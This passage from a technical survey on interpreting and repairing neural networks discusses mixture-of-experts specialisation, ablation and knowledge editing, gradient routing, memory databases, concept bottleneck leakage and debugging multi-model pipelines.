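However, Herbst and colleagues trained each expert's probe only on tokens that the router had already sent to that expert, so the router had done some of the sorting. If 90% of the sampled tokens reaching an expert are verbs and no one rebalances the sample, a probe that labels every token a verb gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. F1 combines precision, the share of positive labels that are right, with recall, the share of real cases found. The paper also reported the best expert or layer for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts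 and OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so OLMoE had more chances of a high score by luck. The router does the same sorting whenever the model runs, so the result is still useful for interpreting an active expert, but it doesn't show that the concept is missing from other experts.

The researchers then had a language model describe whole experts, each from 20 passages in which the expert made some of its largest contributions to the residual stream. A second model used the description to distinguish ten more such passages from ten in which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects like biology. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 completes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

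They also wrote prompts to match the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among its layer's top eight contributors to the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the expert ran and its contribution wasn't negative. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, which is no better than the 87.5% expected by chance for a single token. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is still evidence that the descriptions help predict when an expert runs. But they didn't switch any experts off, so the test doesn't show that the model needs them.

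Some descriptions were wrong in ways that could mislead an engineer making repairs. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the language model described it as completing abbreviations. The expert also completed file paths, web addresses, and words like "Answers" and "jungle". An engineer who changed this expert and tested only abbreviations would miss most of the possible side effects.

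### Bruises, diodes and brand names

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that such mixtures are normal. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. An expert with one coherent subject would have a count of 1. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, on average. The observed average was 11.3 in a late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE.

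One expert in gpt-oss-20b, for example, responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to program code, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

Both benchmarks are approximate. With 50 clusters, even a purely medical expert might have features for anatomy, diseases and procedures in three different clusters, so a benchmark of 1 is too strict. If the clusters differ in size, chance would give fewer than 16.6. The experts could therefore be closer to either extreme than the figures suggest, but 11 clusters seem unlikely to cover only one subject.

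Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The first is that features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, as in superposition. For example, bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same sentence, whereas an expert for all of medicine would often have to handle several related features at once.

The second is load balancing. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 tokens, all from medical texts, and a layer has ten experts. An even load is 100 tokens per expert, so the penalty pushes medical tokens towards all ten. This effect depends on each batch covering few subjects. OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which probably covered many, yet its experts were about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b. Load balancing is therefore unlikely to be the main reason in OLMoE, unless its developers calculated the penalty on much smaller parts of each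 batch.

To describe an expert, Lasy and colleagues gave a language model passages grouped by feature, including some where the feature was present but the router chose other experts. A second model then used the description to predict which passages would use the expert:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
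| Passages grouped by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These F1 scores aren't comparable with the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported. They used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Here only 15% of passages were positive, and the same strategy would score 0.26.

Even a score of 0.49 is low for checking a repair. In one version of the method with about this score, the descriptions identified 64% of the passages for which the model used a given expert. An engineer who relied on them to choose tests would miss about a third of the passages that a change to the expert could affect.

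### Clean neurons in mixed experts

The two papers mostly measure different things. Herbst and colleagues examined neurons inside an expert and the passages where it contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues examined everything that makes the router choose it. An expert could have one neuron for bruises and another for diodes, each easy to interpret, and still have no single function. The papers do conflict over whether a short label describes a whole expert. On that question, the evidence favours Lasy and colleagues, because their test covers the expert's ordinary use as well as its strongest contributions.

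A toy model suggests that clean neurons and mixed experts may have the same cause. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among four, ten or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension stored fewer features. Features in different experts can't interfere, just as editing one block of a linear memory doesn't change the other blocks. Lasy and colleagues point out that features then compete only with others in the same expert, so it helps to put features that rarely occur together in the same expert.

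The dense version reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues also used artificial, independent features, so the result supports an explanation but doesn't show that it applies to language models.

Evidence from real models also indicates that each expert handles a mix of domains, but not a random one. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by how much they contributed on texts from different domains, such as mathematics, medicine and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15% to 24% between domains. Among neurons selected for just one domain, 66% to 83% were in the 13% to 23% of experts where that domain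 was over-represented. Those experts also served other domains, so an engineer looking for medical computation would do better to start with neurons than with whole experts.

Ye and colleagues propose a larger unit, the path a token takes through the experts of successive layers. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine middle layers. Single experts mixed unrelated concepts, but tokens on the same path usually had related meanings, even in different languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. However, paths are more useful for describing a computation than for repairing it. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, so each expert is on many of them, and changing an expert to repair one path also changes the others.

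### Designs with single-purpose experts

If the problem is that there are more jobs than experts, one remedy is to add experts. Monet, a 2025 design by Park and colleagues, does this on a large scale so that a model's abilities can be changed by switching experts on or off. Lasy and colleagues cite it as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. MoE-X, another 2025 design, uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that favours sparse activity.

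Lasy and colleagues object that MoE-X needs more experts than is efficient for the available computation, and more than successful open models typically have. Very small experts also cause the same difficulty as the postage program with 40 components, because a behaviour then depends on more experts and on how the router combines them.

### Switching experts off

A description of an expert is only a hypothesis about what would break without it. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested the effects by removing experts from OLMoE while it processed a token. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by less than about 8%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing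 seven raised it by 0.431, which typically lowers that probability by about 35%.

A few tokens could depend heavily on one expert without changing these averages much. But the averages suggest that when an engineer removes a faulty expert from an early layer, the output will often barely change, as happens with self-repair in dense models. To predict which of a token's active experts mattered more, Engmann and colleagues tried four common statistics, including how often the router chooses an expert and how strong its output is, in five layers of each of three models. None was reliable, so the engineer has to ablate the experts. For one token in Qwen3-30B-A3B that takes 384 tests, which is manageable, but testing every pair in case two experts can compensate for each other would take 73,536.

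Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, instead forced tokens through chosen experts. When they sent a colon in Python code along the path normally used for clock times, the share of digits in Qwen3's continuation rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability stayed below 1% and the generated text hardly changed. The intervention gave each target expert about 96% of the weight in its layer, while a top expert normally gets about 42%.

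So experts can push the output in a particular direction, but this doesn't show that the model relies on them when it routes tokens itself. Athmaram and colleagues tested for this reliance by removing one expert that the router had chosen for a concept and comparing the result with removing a similar expert not linked to the concept. They found no reliable difference for religion or clock times, and call the test inconclusive.

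Removing several experts at once can have a more specific effect. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identifies experts for individual facts using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not others. Disabling the experts found for a question broke the answer much more often than disabling random ones. In GLM-4.5-Air, 69 of 381 facts (18%) were lost in every language. Disabling experts found for a different question was only 2% to 3% more disruptive than disabling random experts, so the chosen experts weren't simply important for all questions. But disabling that many random experts already did noticeable damage, so the method is better for locating a fact than for removing it.

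### Editing facts inside experts

An engineer can also edit an expert instead of removing it. Each expert's second weight matrix works as a separate linear memory, so an engineer could in principle apply methods like MEMIT and AlphaEdit to it. Facts that don't use the edited expert stay the same in that layer, but facts that do may change more than they would in a dense model.

Suppose an edit has to shift the layer's output by 1 and changes only an expert with a weight of 0.2. The expert's own output must then move by 5. If another fact gives this expert a weight of 0.6, and its key has a cosine of 0.1 with the edited fact's key, the layer's output for that other fact moves by 0.6 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.3, compared with 0.1 in an undivided memory.

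Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoEEdit* that changing one layer's output also changes the next router's input, so later layers may choose different experts. They measure this with routing similarity, which is the number of experts chosen both before and after the edit divided by the number chosen at either time. If the edit replaces one of the eight experts chosen for a token, the routing similarity is 7/9, or 78%.

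Their method, MoEEdit, limits these shifts by applying AlphaEdit's restriction to each expert separately. If the output for the preserved facts is unchanged, later routers receive the same input and select the same experts. MoEEdit also updates experts one at a time, because solving for all 128 experts of a Qwen3 layer together would involve a matrix with 98,304 rows and columns.

*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) compares several methods after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B. On facts that were supposed to stay the same, MoEEdit kept routing similarity at 87% to 90%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 25% to 31%. Similarity would be 88% if about half the tokens swapped one expert in each layer. Over 48 layers, nearly every token would then pass through at least one different expert. This needn't change the answers, since experts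 are often redundant, but an engineer can't assume that an edit to one expert affects only the tokens routed to it.

### What an expert's boundary leaves unspecified

An expert has an exact boundary in the model's architecture. Its weights are separate, its input and output are easy to record, and the router's selections show when it runs. A characterised interface would also specify what the expert should return and what the rest of the model relies on it for. For the expert that handles bruises and diodes, this would require tests covering injuries, code, brand names and electronic components, plus any uses missing from the description.

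The tests would also have to cover the expert's effect on later routing. Ye and colleagues split the residual stream at each layer into the part that the router can read and the part that it can't. The unreadable part better predicted which expert the next layer would choose. Experts evidently process information that their own layer's router can't read and turn it into something the next router uses. A replacement expert could therefore pass its own tests and still cause later layers to choose the wrong experts.

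## Giving components a fixed job during training

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model fix each expert's boundary, but training determines what the expert does. They could instead choose each part's job in advance, by controlling which weights learn from which text, by keeping facts in a database, or by naming the values that pass from one part to the next. An engineer would then know where to look first for a fault about virology, for example. This helps only if the part does its assigned job and no other part also does it.

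### Sending lessons to chosen weights

Every training example produces a gradient, which gives each weight the direction and size of its next change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control where those changes go. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so if unit v feeds several units u, the gradient at v is

G(v) = Σ α G(u) ∂u/∂v

where ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v does. Ordinary training has α = 1 everywhere. In gradient routing, the builder sets α for each connection and each example. With α = 0, the example teaches nothing through that connection, although activity still flows forward along it.

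In the researchers' simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for everything from 0 to 4. The test is demanding because a network trained on only one group of digits normally encodes the other group fairly well without having seen it.

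They also trained a 28-million-parameter language model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to the model, routed words from those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When some forest stories had no label, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made predictions on other stories worse, in proportion to the amount of text routed. Giving the labelled stories their own expert worked only when every forest story had a label. If any labels were missing, removing that expert made the model better at predicting forest stories.

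Cloud and colleagues attribute the tolerance for missing labels to absorption. Once a part has learned a subject from labelled text, it also becomes active on similar unlabelled text and reduces the error there, leaving less for other weights to learn. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, the output weights for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also pointed along that dimension.

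The results were messier in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where the researchers routed 20 virology words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model was evidently using them for much besides virology. After brief retraining on web text and two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text but only 0.03 above on web text. Some virology knowledge had therefore been confined to those neurons, but deleting them also damaged the model's general performance enough to require retraining.

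Routing can separate behaviours, not just subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid, though in many episodes the reward was the same for both. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts only when the reward for reaching them was different. With routing, each labelled episode updated either a diamond expert or a ghost expert, and the researchers then ran the diamond expert alone. With 5% of squares under supervision, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

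### Training the rest of the network to work alone

A likely reason for the damage to web text is that the rest of the network had never had to manage without the virology neurons. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give it practice. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | While the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
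|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | All weights active | Only the subject's weights |
| Labelled as something else | Subject's weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

The method computes all gradients normally, then discards the unwanted ones. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked them during backpropagation, which also alters the gradients of weights in earlier layers that should still be updated.

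Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with models trained without the biology articles, and with models trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. The figures below are compute penalties, where 99% means that an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 1% of its training compute.

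| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, then removal | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| No biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| No biology or related articles | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the same compute on fewer subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either kind of filtering, probably because biology also appears in articles with other labels. Masking kept much more of the related subjects than strict filtering did, but considerably less than lighter filtering did.

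A high loss doesn't prove that knowledge has gone, since a little retraining may bring it back. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of retraining on a mixture of biology and other text to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. The lightly filtered model needed 325, and a model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure needed 50. However, when Shilov and colleagues matched the models for general ability, the masked model recovered faster than the lightly filtered one at first, before the two converged. The researchers think some of the biology was removed only superficially.

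One test of missing labels used a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had in effect reached the other weights. Filtering by the same labels would have left all of the unlabelled text in the training data. The proportion that reached the other weights fell as the models grew from eight million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current systems are far larger.

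For repair, the biggest weakness is that the Wikipedia model did poorly on biology even before the biology weights were removed, with a compute penalty of 85%. One attention head and 64 neurons per block had too little capacity, or too little help from the other weights, to learn the subject properly. A larger biology part and looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after removal also fell, from 99% to 88%, which means more of the model's biology ability survived outside the biology part.

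### Modules that switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues scaled the idea up to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Each MLP layer in their model has a large core, which is always active, and a small module for each special subject. Labels determine which module runs during training, so the model has no router. A virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). The model processes some general texts with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with that module active.

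The aim is to give trusted users abilities that others don't get, such as advanced virology. The usual way to be sure that a model lacks knowledge of a subject is to train a separate model without it. Covering five combinations of subjects this way takes five training runs, while the modular model covers them all in one.

In a test on children's stories, four of 48 topics had their own modules. Roland and colleagues report compute ratios, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss:

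| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core with modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Experts with no shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

After the removal, the model predicts the topics no better than models that never saw them, so a ratio of 0.77 does not mean the removal was poor. Most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it learns from the other stories. Without a core to hold that English (last row), every expert has to learn it again from its own small share of the text.

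The small modules therefore need the core to work, which limits how much they help with repairs. If the model misuses a virology term, an engineer can switch off the virology module and see whether the error goes away. If it doesn't, the fault is in the core, which is as dense as any other network and is used for every subject.

In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for four technical subjects, the modules again came close to matching separate filtered models. When half the training text had no labels, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Switching on all the modules together didn't weaken performance on virology, although the model had never trained that way. Low-rank adapters trained on top of a finished core did nearly as well on their own but usually interfered with one another when combined. The gap between kept and removed subjects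 widened as models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters, much as it did for filtered models.

These figures all come from predicting text before any training to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that later training would blur the separation. Each module also covers a whole subject, so correcting one false statement about a virus would still mean editing or retraining the virology module and checking every other fact in it. Roland and colleagues describe concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that uses sparse masks to isolate large numbers of individual facts, which is closer to what this kind of repair requires.

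### Experts trained on separate data

Labels are unnecessary if each component is trained only on its own data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a mixture of experts for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their text. Each contributor starts from the same public model with seven billion parameters, adds a copy of its MLP layers beside the originals, and trains only the copy and one row of the router's matrix. The developers then assemble the final model by combining the trained copies, which serve as its experts, and stacking the router rows.

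In a version with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, training each expert beside the frozen public one gave an average score of 46.7 over 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 when the contributors trained their experts without it. Then tuning the router on public text raised the 46.7 to 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data at once scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Training experts independently therefore does about as well at a fixed compute budget, but joint training gets more out of the same data if compute is plentiful.

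An engineer can remove an expert by deleting its weights and its row of the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from their eight-expert model, its news writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed. Since no other expert had learned from the news data, the deletion removes everything the model took directly from it. (The tuning step leaves a small indirect trace, because a classifier that has seen each contributor's data picks the public text for it.)

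But removing a data set does not necessarily remove an ability. The public model, whose training data excluded news articles, already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. A flaw in the full model's news stories may therefore come from the public text, in which case deleting the news expert would not remove it. Tests for leftover data have a similar problem, because a model can reproduce text it was not trained on. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, the model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word. The public model reproduced 0.1% without having been trained on any of them, since some openings have only one natural continuation.

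This design comes closest to allowing repair by replacing a component. A contributor can retrain one expert and send in a new version without changing anyone else's weights. The engineer still has to test the assembled model, because the new expert may receive tokens that used to go to another.

### Facts in a database

An expert still stores facts in weights that nobody can read. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, by Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), moves specific facts into a database and trains the model to look them up. These systems are now usually called limited-memory language models.

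Suppose the training text states that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio. An annotating model inserts a lookup before "Ajaccio", with the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birthplace", and adds the answer to the database. The training loss includes the query but leaves out "Ajaccio", so the model learns to write the right query and isn't trained to memorise the answer. In use, the trained model writes a query, the database returns the best match, and the model continues the text from there.

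An engineer can read what passes between the model and the database. If the trained model writes that Napoleon was born in Rome, the engineer can use the record of the lookup to distinguish three possible faults. The model may have sent the wrong query, the search may have matched the wrong entry, or the entry itself may be false. Only a false entry requires a change to the database, and only one line has to be edited.

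To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each. They deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about the deleted authors, and its other abilities stayed the same. The strongest competing method, negative preference optimisation, retrains the weights to avoid the unwanted answers. It made the model worse at other things.

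Invented authors are an easy case, because the facts about them appear nowhere else. Real facts turn up in many places, and the model can learn one from any mention that the annotating model fails to mark. Zhao and colleagues checked what the weights still held by switching off the database of a 382-million-parameter model:

| Model | Facts supported in biographies | Short statements completed correctly |
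|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

Without the database, the model still completed nearly three quarters as many statements as the ordinary one. It could guess some of these, since a name often suggests a nationality. It may also store more facts than this score indicates, because it was never trained to answer without lookups. Deleting a database entry therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stop giving the answer.

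Deleting an entry can also cause the search to return a similar one in its place. The search accepts any entry whose similarity to the query is at least 0.6. If someone deletes Napoleon's birthplace, the next best match might be the birthplace of Napoleon II, and the model would confidently write "Paris". The engineer needs to rerun the query after every deletion.

A successor, *Co-LMLM*, by Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), replaces the written query with a vector taken from the model's last layer. It can store any short phrase, not only facts that fit an entity and a relation. A version with 360 million parameters scored about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions, and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The engineer can still read each returned phrase and trace it to a source document, but can no longer read the query. The index also holds a separate entry for every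 marked phrase in the text, about 240 million for Wikipedia. Napoleon's birthplace probably appears in dozens of them, and if the engineer removes the best match, the next best takes its place.

### Memory slots inside the model

A trainable memory layer replaces an MLP layer with a large table of keys and values, and each token reads only the few slots whose keys best match its query. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues built tables with up to 128 billion parameters in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). Models with these layers outperformed dense models that used more than twice the compute, especially on factual tasks.

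Searching so many keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. A version for the Qwen model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) has 128 first halves and 128 second halves, which combine into 128 × 128 = 16,384 slots. The layer compares the query with 256 half-keys instead of 16,384 whole ones.

The slots are hard to interpret because their keys and values are both vectors learned in training. Feldman and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect or edit such a memory directly. In the Qwen version, each token reads at least 16 slots in each of three layers, so one fact may be spread over dozens of slots that are also used for other facts.

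Engineers can still use the slots to limit where new learning goes. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trains only the slots that activate often on the new data and rarely on the original training text. A slot that activates on every comma stays frozen, however often it activates on the new data. Like ROME's covariance term, this protects old knowledge during new learning. The method doesn't depend on the much stricter condition that deleting one slot removes exactly one fact.

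### Correcting a named concept

A concept bottleneck model specifies the contents of an interface before training. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, mainly for images. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets it out, one network turns the input x into a list of concept values, and a second predicts the label from that list:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

For example, a bird classifier might have two concepts, webbed feet and a hooked bill, and compute

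gull score = 3 × webbed feet,  eagle score = 2 × hooked bill

In a photograph of a gull with its feet in shadow, the first network gives the concept "webbed feet" a value of 0.2 and "hooked bill" 0.4. The scores are 0.6 for gull and 0.8 for eagle, so the network wrongly answers "eagle". Someone who knows the bird sees that the value for webbed feet is too low and sets it to 1. The gull score rises to 3, and the answer becomes "gull".

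This finds the fault in one reading, but it corrects the prediction for only one photograph. For a lasting repair, the engineer could retrain the first network on photographs of birds with shaded feet, then compare its concept values with the true ones, without changing or retesting the second network.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends such corrections to a model of images and text. In one example, a person sets the concept "barbershop" to zero for the text "a sign that says barbershop". In a larger test, the researchers raised the values of the concepts that the labels marked as present in each image. This helped much more than a control in which the edits no longer matched the concepts' names, so the names describe what the values control. However, the labels supplied the right concepts in this test, and an engineer with a new photograph would have to identify them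 without labels.

### When a concept value means more than its name

A concept value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the bird classifier must also distinguish gulls from ducks. Both have webbed feet, so the true value is 1 for each. But the first network happens to give gulls 0.9 and ducks 0.8, and the second network learns to use the difference. If a duck with shaded feet gets 0.2 and a person correctly changes it to 1, the model misclassifies the duck as a gull, because 1 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.8.

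*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, task leakage, with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted value, C the true one and Y the label. With equal numbers of gulls and ducks, the true value reveals nothing about which bird it is, and the predicted value reveals everything, which is one bit. Concepts can also leak information about one another, for instance if the value for webbed feet also encodes the shape of the bill.

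Real values are continuous and noisy, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested one estimate mainly on artificial data, where they could control the leakage. The estimate followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

How the two networks train affects how much can leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the three schemes that Koh and colleagues proposed. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels, so it is never trained on the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's predictions and can use any pattern in them. In joint training, both networks learn together, and the first can develop such patterns because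 they improve the final answer.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard concept bottlenecks, which also prevent this leakage by rounding every value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second network. In the example, gulls and ducks would both get 1, so the classifier could no longer tell them apart unless its builders added a concept that distinguishes them, such as a flat bill. The accuracy lost by removing leakage therefore partly reflects an incomplete list of concepts.

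### Routes around the interface

A low leakage score can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on how much extra information their concept values carry, with zero meaning none:

| Design | About the label | About other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
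| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model seems almost perfect only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values don't have to carry extra information. Those values may be accurate and readable, but a person who corrects one has no reason to expect the label to change accordingly.

Other designs give the second network both the concepts and some unrestricted information from the image. Suppose the bird classifier also adds 3 to the eagle score for any bird on a cliff. For the shaded gull, correcting the webbed-feet concept raises the gull score to 3 as before, but the eagle score is now 3.8. The classifier still labels the bird an eagle, and the list of concepts doesn't show why.

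Supplying wrong concept values on purpose can reveal such a route. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) gives models correct concept values, then incorrect ones, and measures how much accuracy rises and falls. If a model stays accurate when its concepts are wrong, it must be getting its answers another way. The test needs both kinds of values because correct ones can do little to improve a model that is already right most of the time.

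Replacing the second network with a language model makes the interface easier to use but makes it harder to ensure that the answer depends only on the concepts. *Chat-CBM* (2025) passes the concepts to a frozen language model as text, so a person can correct, delete or add concepts in words. The language model also gets a shortlist of possible answers, which a separate classifier produces from the numerical concept values, so information leaked into those values can still reach the answer. The answer may also depend on what the language model learned about the subject in training, which no list of concepts describes.

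An interface helps repair only if nothing important bypasses it, but builders often allow some bypassing because preventing it reduces performance. Roland and colleagues let the core learn from half of the virology texts. Shilov and colleagues got a more capable biology part by masking less strictly. Concept models can lose substantial accuracy when they predict the label from the concepts alone. So an engineer can't infer from the design how much bypasses the interface, and has to measure it in the finished system.

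The test with false values would work for a database too. An engineer could replace 1,000 true entries with plausible false ones, ask the model about each, and count how often it still gives the old answer. If that happened for 50 of them, the engineer could repair each of the other 950 by changing a line of text. For the 50, the engineer would have to use the same methods as in any dense network to find what else supplies the answer.

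## Finding the faulty component in a system of several models

A language model and the database it queries are separate components that exchange readable messages. Many AI systems connect several models and ordinary programs in the same way, and each does part of a task. In a multi-agent system, for example, one language model may plan the work, another may browse the web and a third may write code. Each model, together with its instructions and tools, is called an agent. An engineer can read what one agent sends to another without decoding activations, so finding a fault should resemble debugging the postage program.

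### Replacing a message and rerunning the system

Suppose a company uses three models to process expense claims. A reader turns a photographed receipt into a short description, a classifier assigns the claim to a category, and a judge applies the company's rules and approves or rejects it. The system rejects a €48 taxi ride that the rules allow. An engineer could then:

1. **Log** every message that crosses a boundary between models.
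2. **Find the first wrong message.** The reader wrote "taxi, €48", which is correct. The classifier wrote "entertainment", which is wrong.
3. **Replace it and rerun** everything after it. If the judge approves the claim once the category is "travel", the wrong category caused the rejection. If the judge still rejects it, the judge has a fault of its own.
4. **Repair the component**, for instance by giving the classifier clearer instructions or more training.
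5. **Test the whole system again**, including on claims that it used to handle correctly.

The rerun is needed even after a wrong message turns up, because a later component may have ignored or corrected that message. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one rerun may not be enough. If the unchanged system approves the taxi claim in three out of ten reruns, a single approval after the replacement is weak evidence, but ten approvals out of ten would be strong evidence.

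### Three stages that are each right 95% of the time

Say that each of the three models does its own job correctly on 95% of claims, and that any mistake spoils the decision. If the mistakes are independent, the system is right on

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 86% of claims. Three good components together get one claim in seven wrong. Perfecting any one of them would raise the figure to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

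These figures change if the mistakes are not independent:

| Where the mistakes occur | Whole system | After perfecting one stage |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 86% | 90% |
| Never on the same claim | 85% | 90% |
| Always on the same claims | 95% | 95% |

The last row could describe receipts in a language that none of the models handles well. The system does better overall, but it is harder to repair. Perfecting one or two stages changes nothing, because any remaining stage still fails on the same claims. An engineer who improved only the classifier might wrongly conclude that the repair hadn't worked.

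The estimate also depends on how the engineer tested each stage. Multiplying the three accuracies gives the system's exact accuracy, even without independence, if each stage was tested on real cases that the earlier stages got right. But developers may test a component on tidy inputs they prepared by hand. Suppose every component scores 95% on its own test, but the classifier was tested on tidy inputs and is right on only 85% of the reader's correct, heavily abbreviated descriptions. The system's accuracy then falls to 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 77%.

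### Correcting one part of a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) replaced messages this way on a large scale in a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what the photograph shows, each with a score. A language model, which does not receive the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

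The researchers paid online workers to correct a component's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the resulting captions. This shows roughly what a repair would achieve before anyone builds it. On 1,000 photographs, they found:

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
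| Detector, both | 68.0% |
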